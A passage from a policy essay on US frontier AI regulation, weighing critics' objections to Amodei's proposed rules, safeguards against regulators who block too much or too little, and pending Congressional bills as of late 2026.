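Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, makes nearly the opposite charge. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks rules for companies that can afford "armies of lawyers" would let the leading developers write the rules and keep others out. He also objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could shut it down, which would make the regulator the plan's single point of failure.

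His point about small companies is only partly right. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up like Argil would be exempt. The rules could still discourage a company that was about to cross that threshold, and Khan compares the cost of the audits and evaluations to a tollbooth. Public funding for a company's first evaluation would reduce this cost without exempting a dangerous model. Bullock's and Le Pogam's criticisms can both be true, since a law can be expensive for newcomers to follow and still too weak to stop a dangerous model.

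The objection about officials is better, though Amodei had partly answered it in June by asking for protection against political favouritism. Anthropic's framework makes that protection more concrete by including court hearings, equal treatment and orders that expire. After its own suspension, the company again asked for a transparent, fair process "grounded in technical facts", in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The Supreme Court ruled in June that the president can dismiss a trade commissioner over policy. Courts matter more here as a result, because a commission designed to be independent may no longer be able to resist him.

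These safeguards protect companies from officials who block too much, but they do little when officials fail to block a model they should, perhaps because a company has persuaded them or a president dislikes bad news about AI. Japan's nuclear agency knew that a tsunami could cut off Fukushima's power but did not order any protective measures. An AI law could require the AI agency to publish a reasoned answer within, say, 14 days whenever an evaluator warned of a catastrophic risk. Khan would also have test methods published and limit officials' moves between CAISI and the companies. She warns that without these measures, CAISI would lend its authority to standards that the industry had largely written.

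### Before the new Congress

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, as Parekh notes, but Trump can still veto laws, and he has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces". The FRONTIER Act is the most developed compromise. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and that the whole package might be ready for a vote in December. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the old Congress ends.

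Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks (The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*). Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency that would also deal with competition and personal data. Congress would take longer to agree on such an agency than on a narrow law on catastrophic risks, and more interest groups would have a reason to lobby the agency. As of early December 2026, no federal law required frontier developers to have their models tested before release, and the Commerce Department could still send another company a letter like the one it sent Anthropic.
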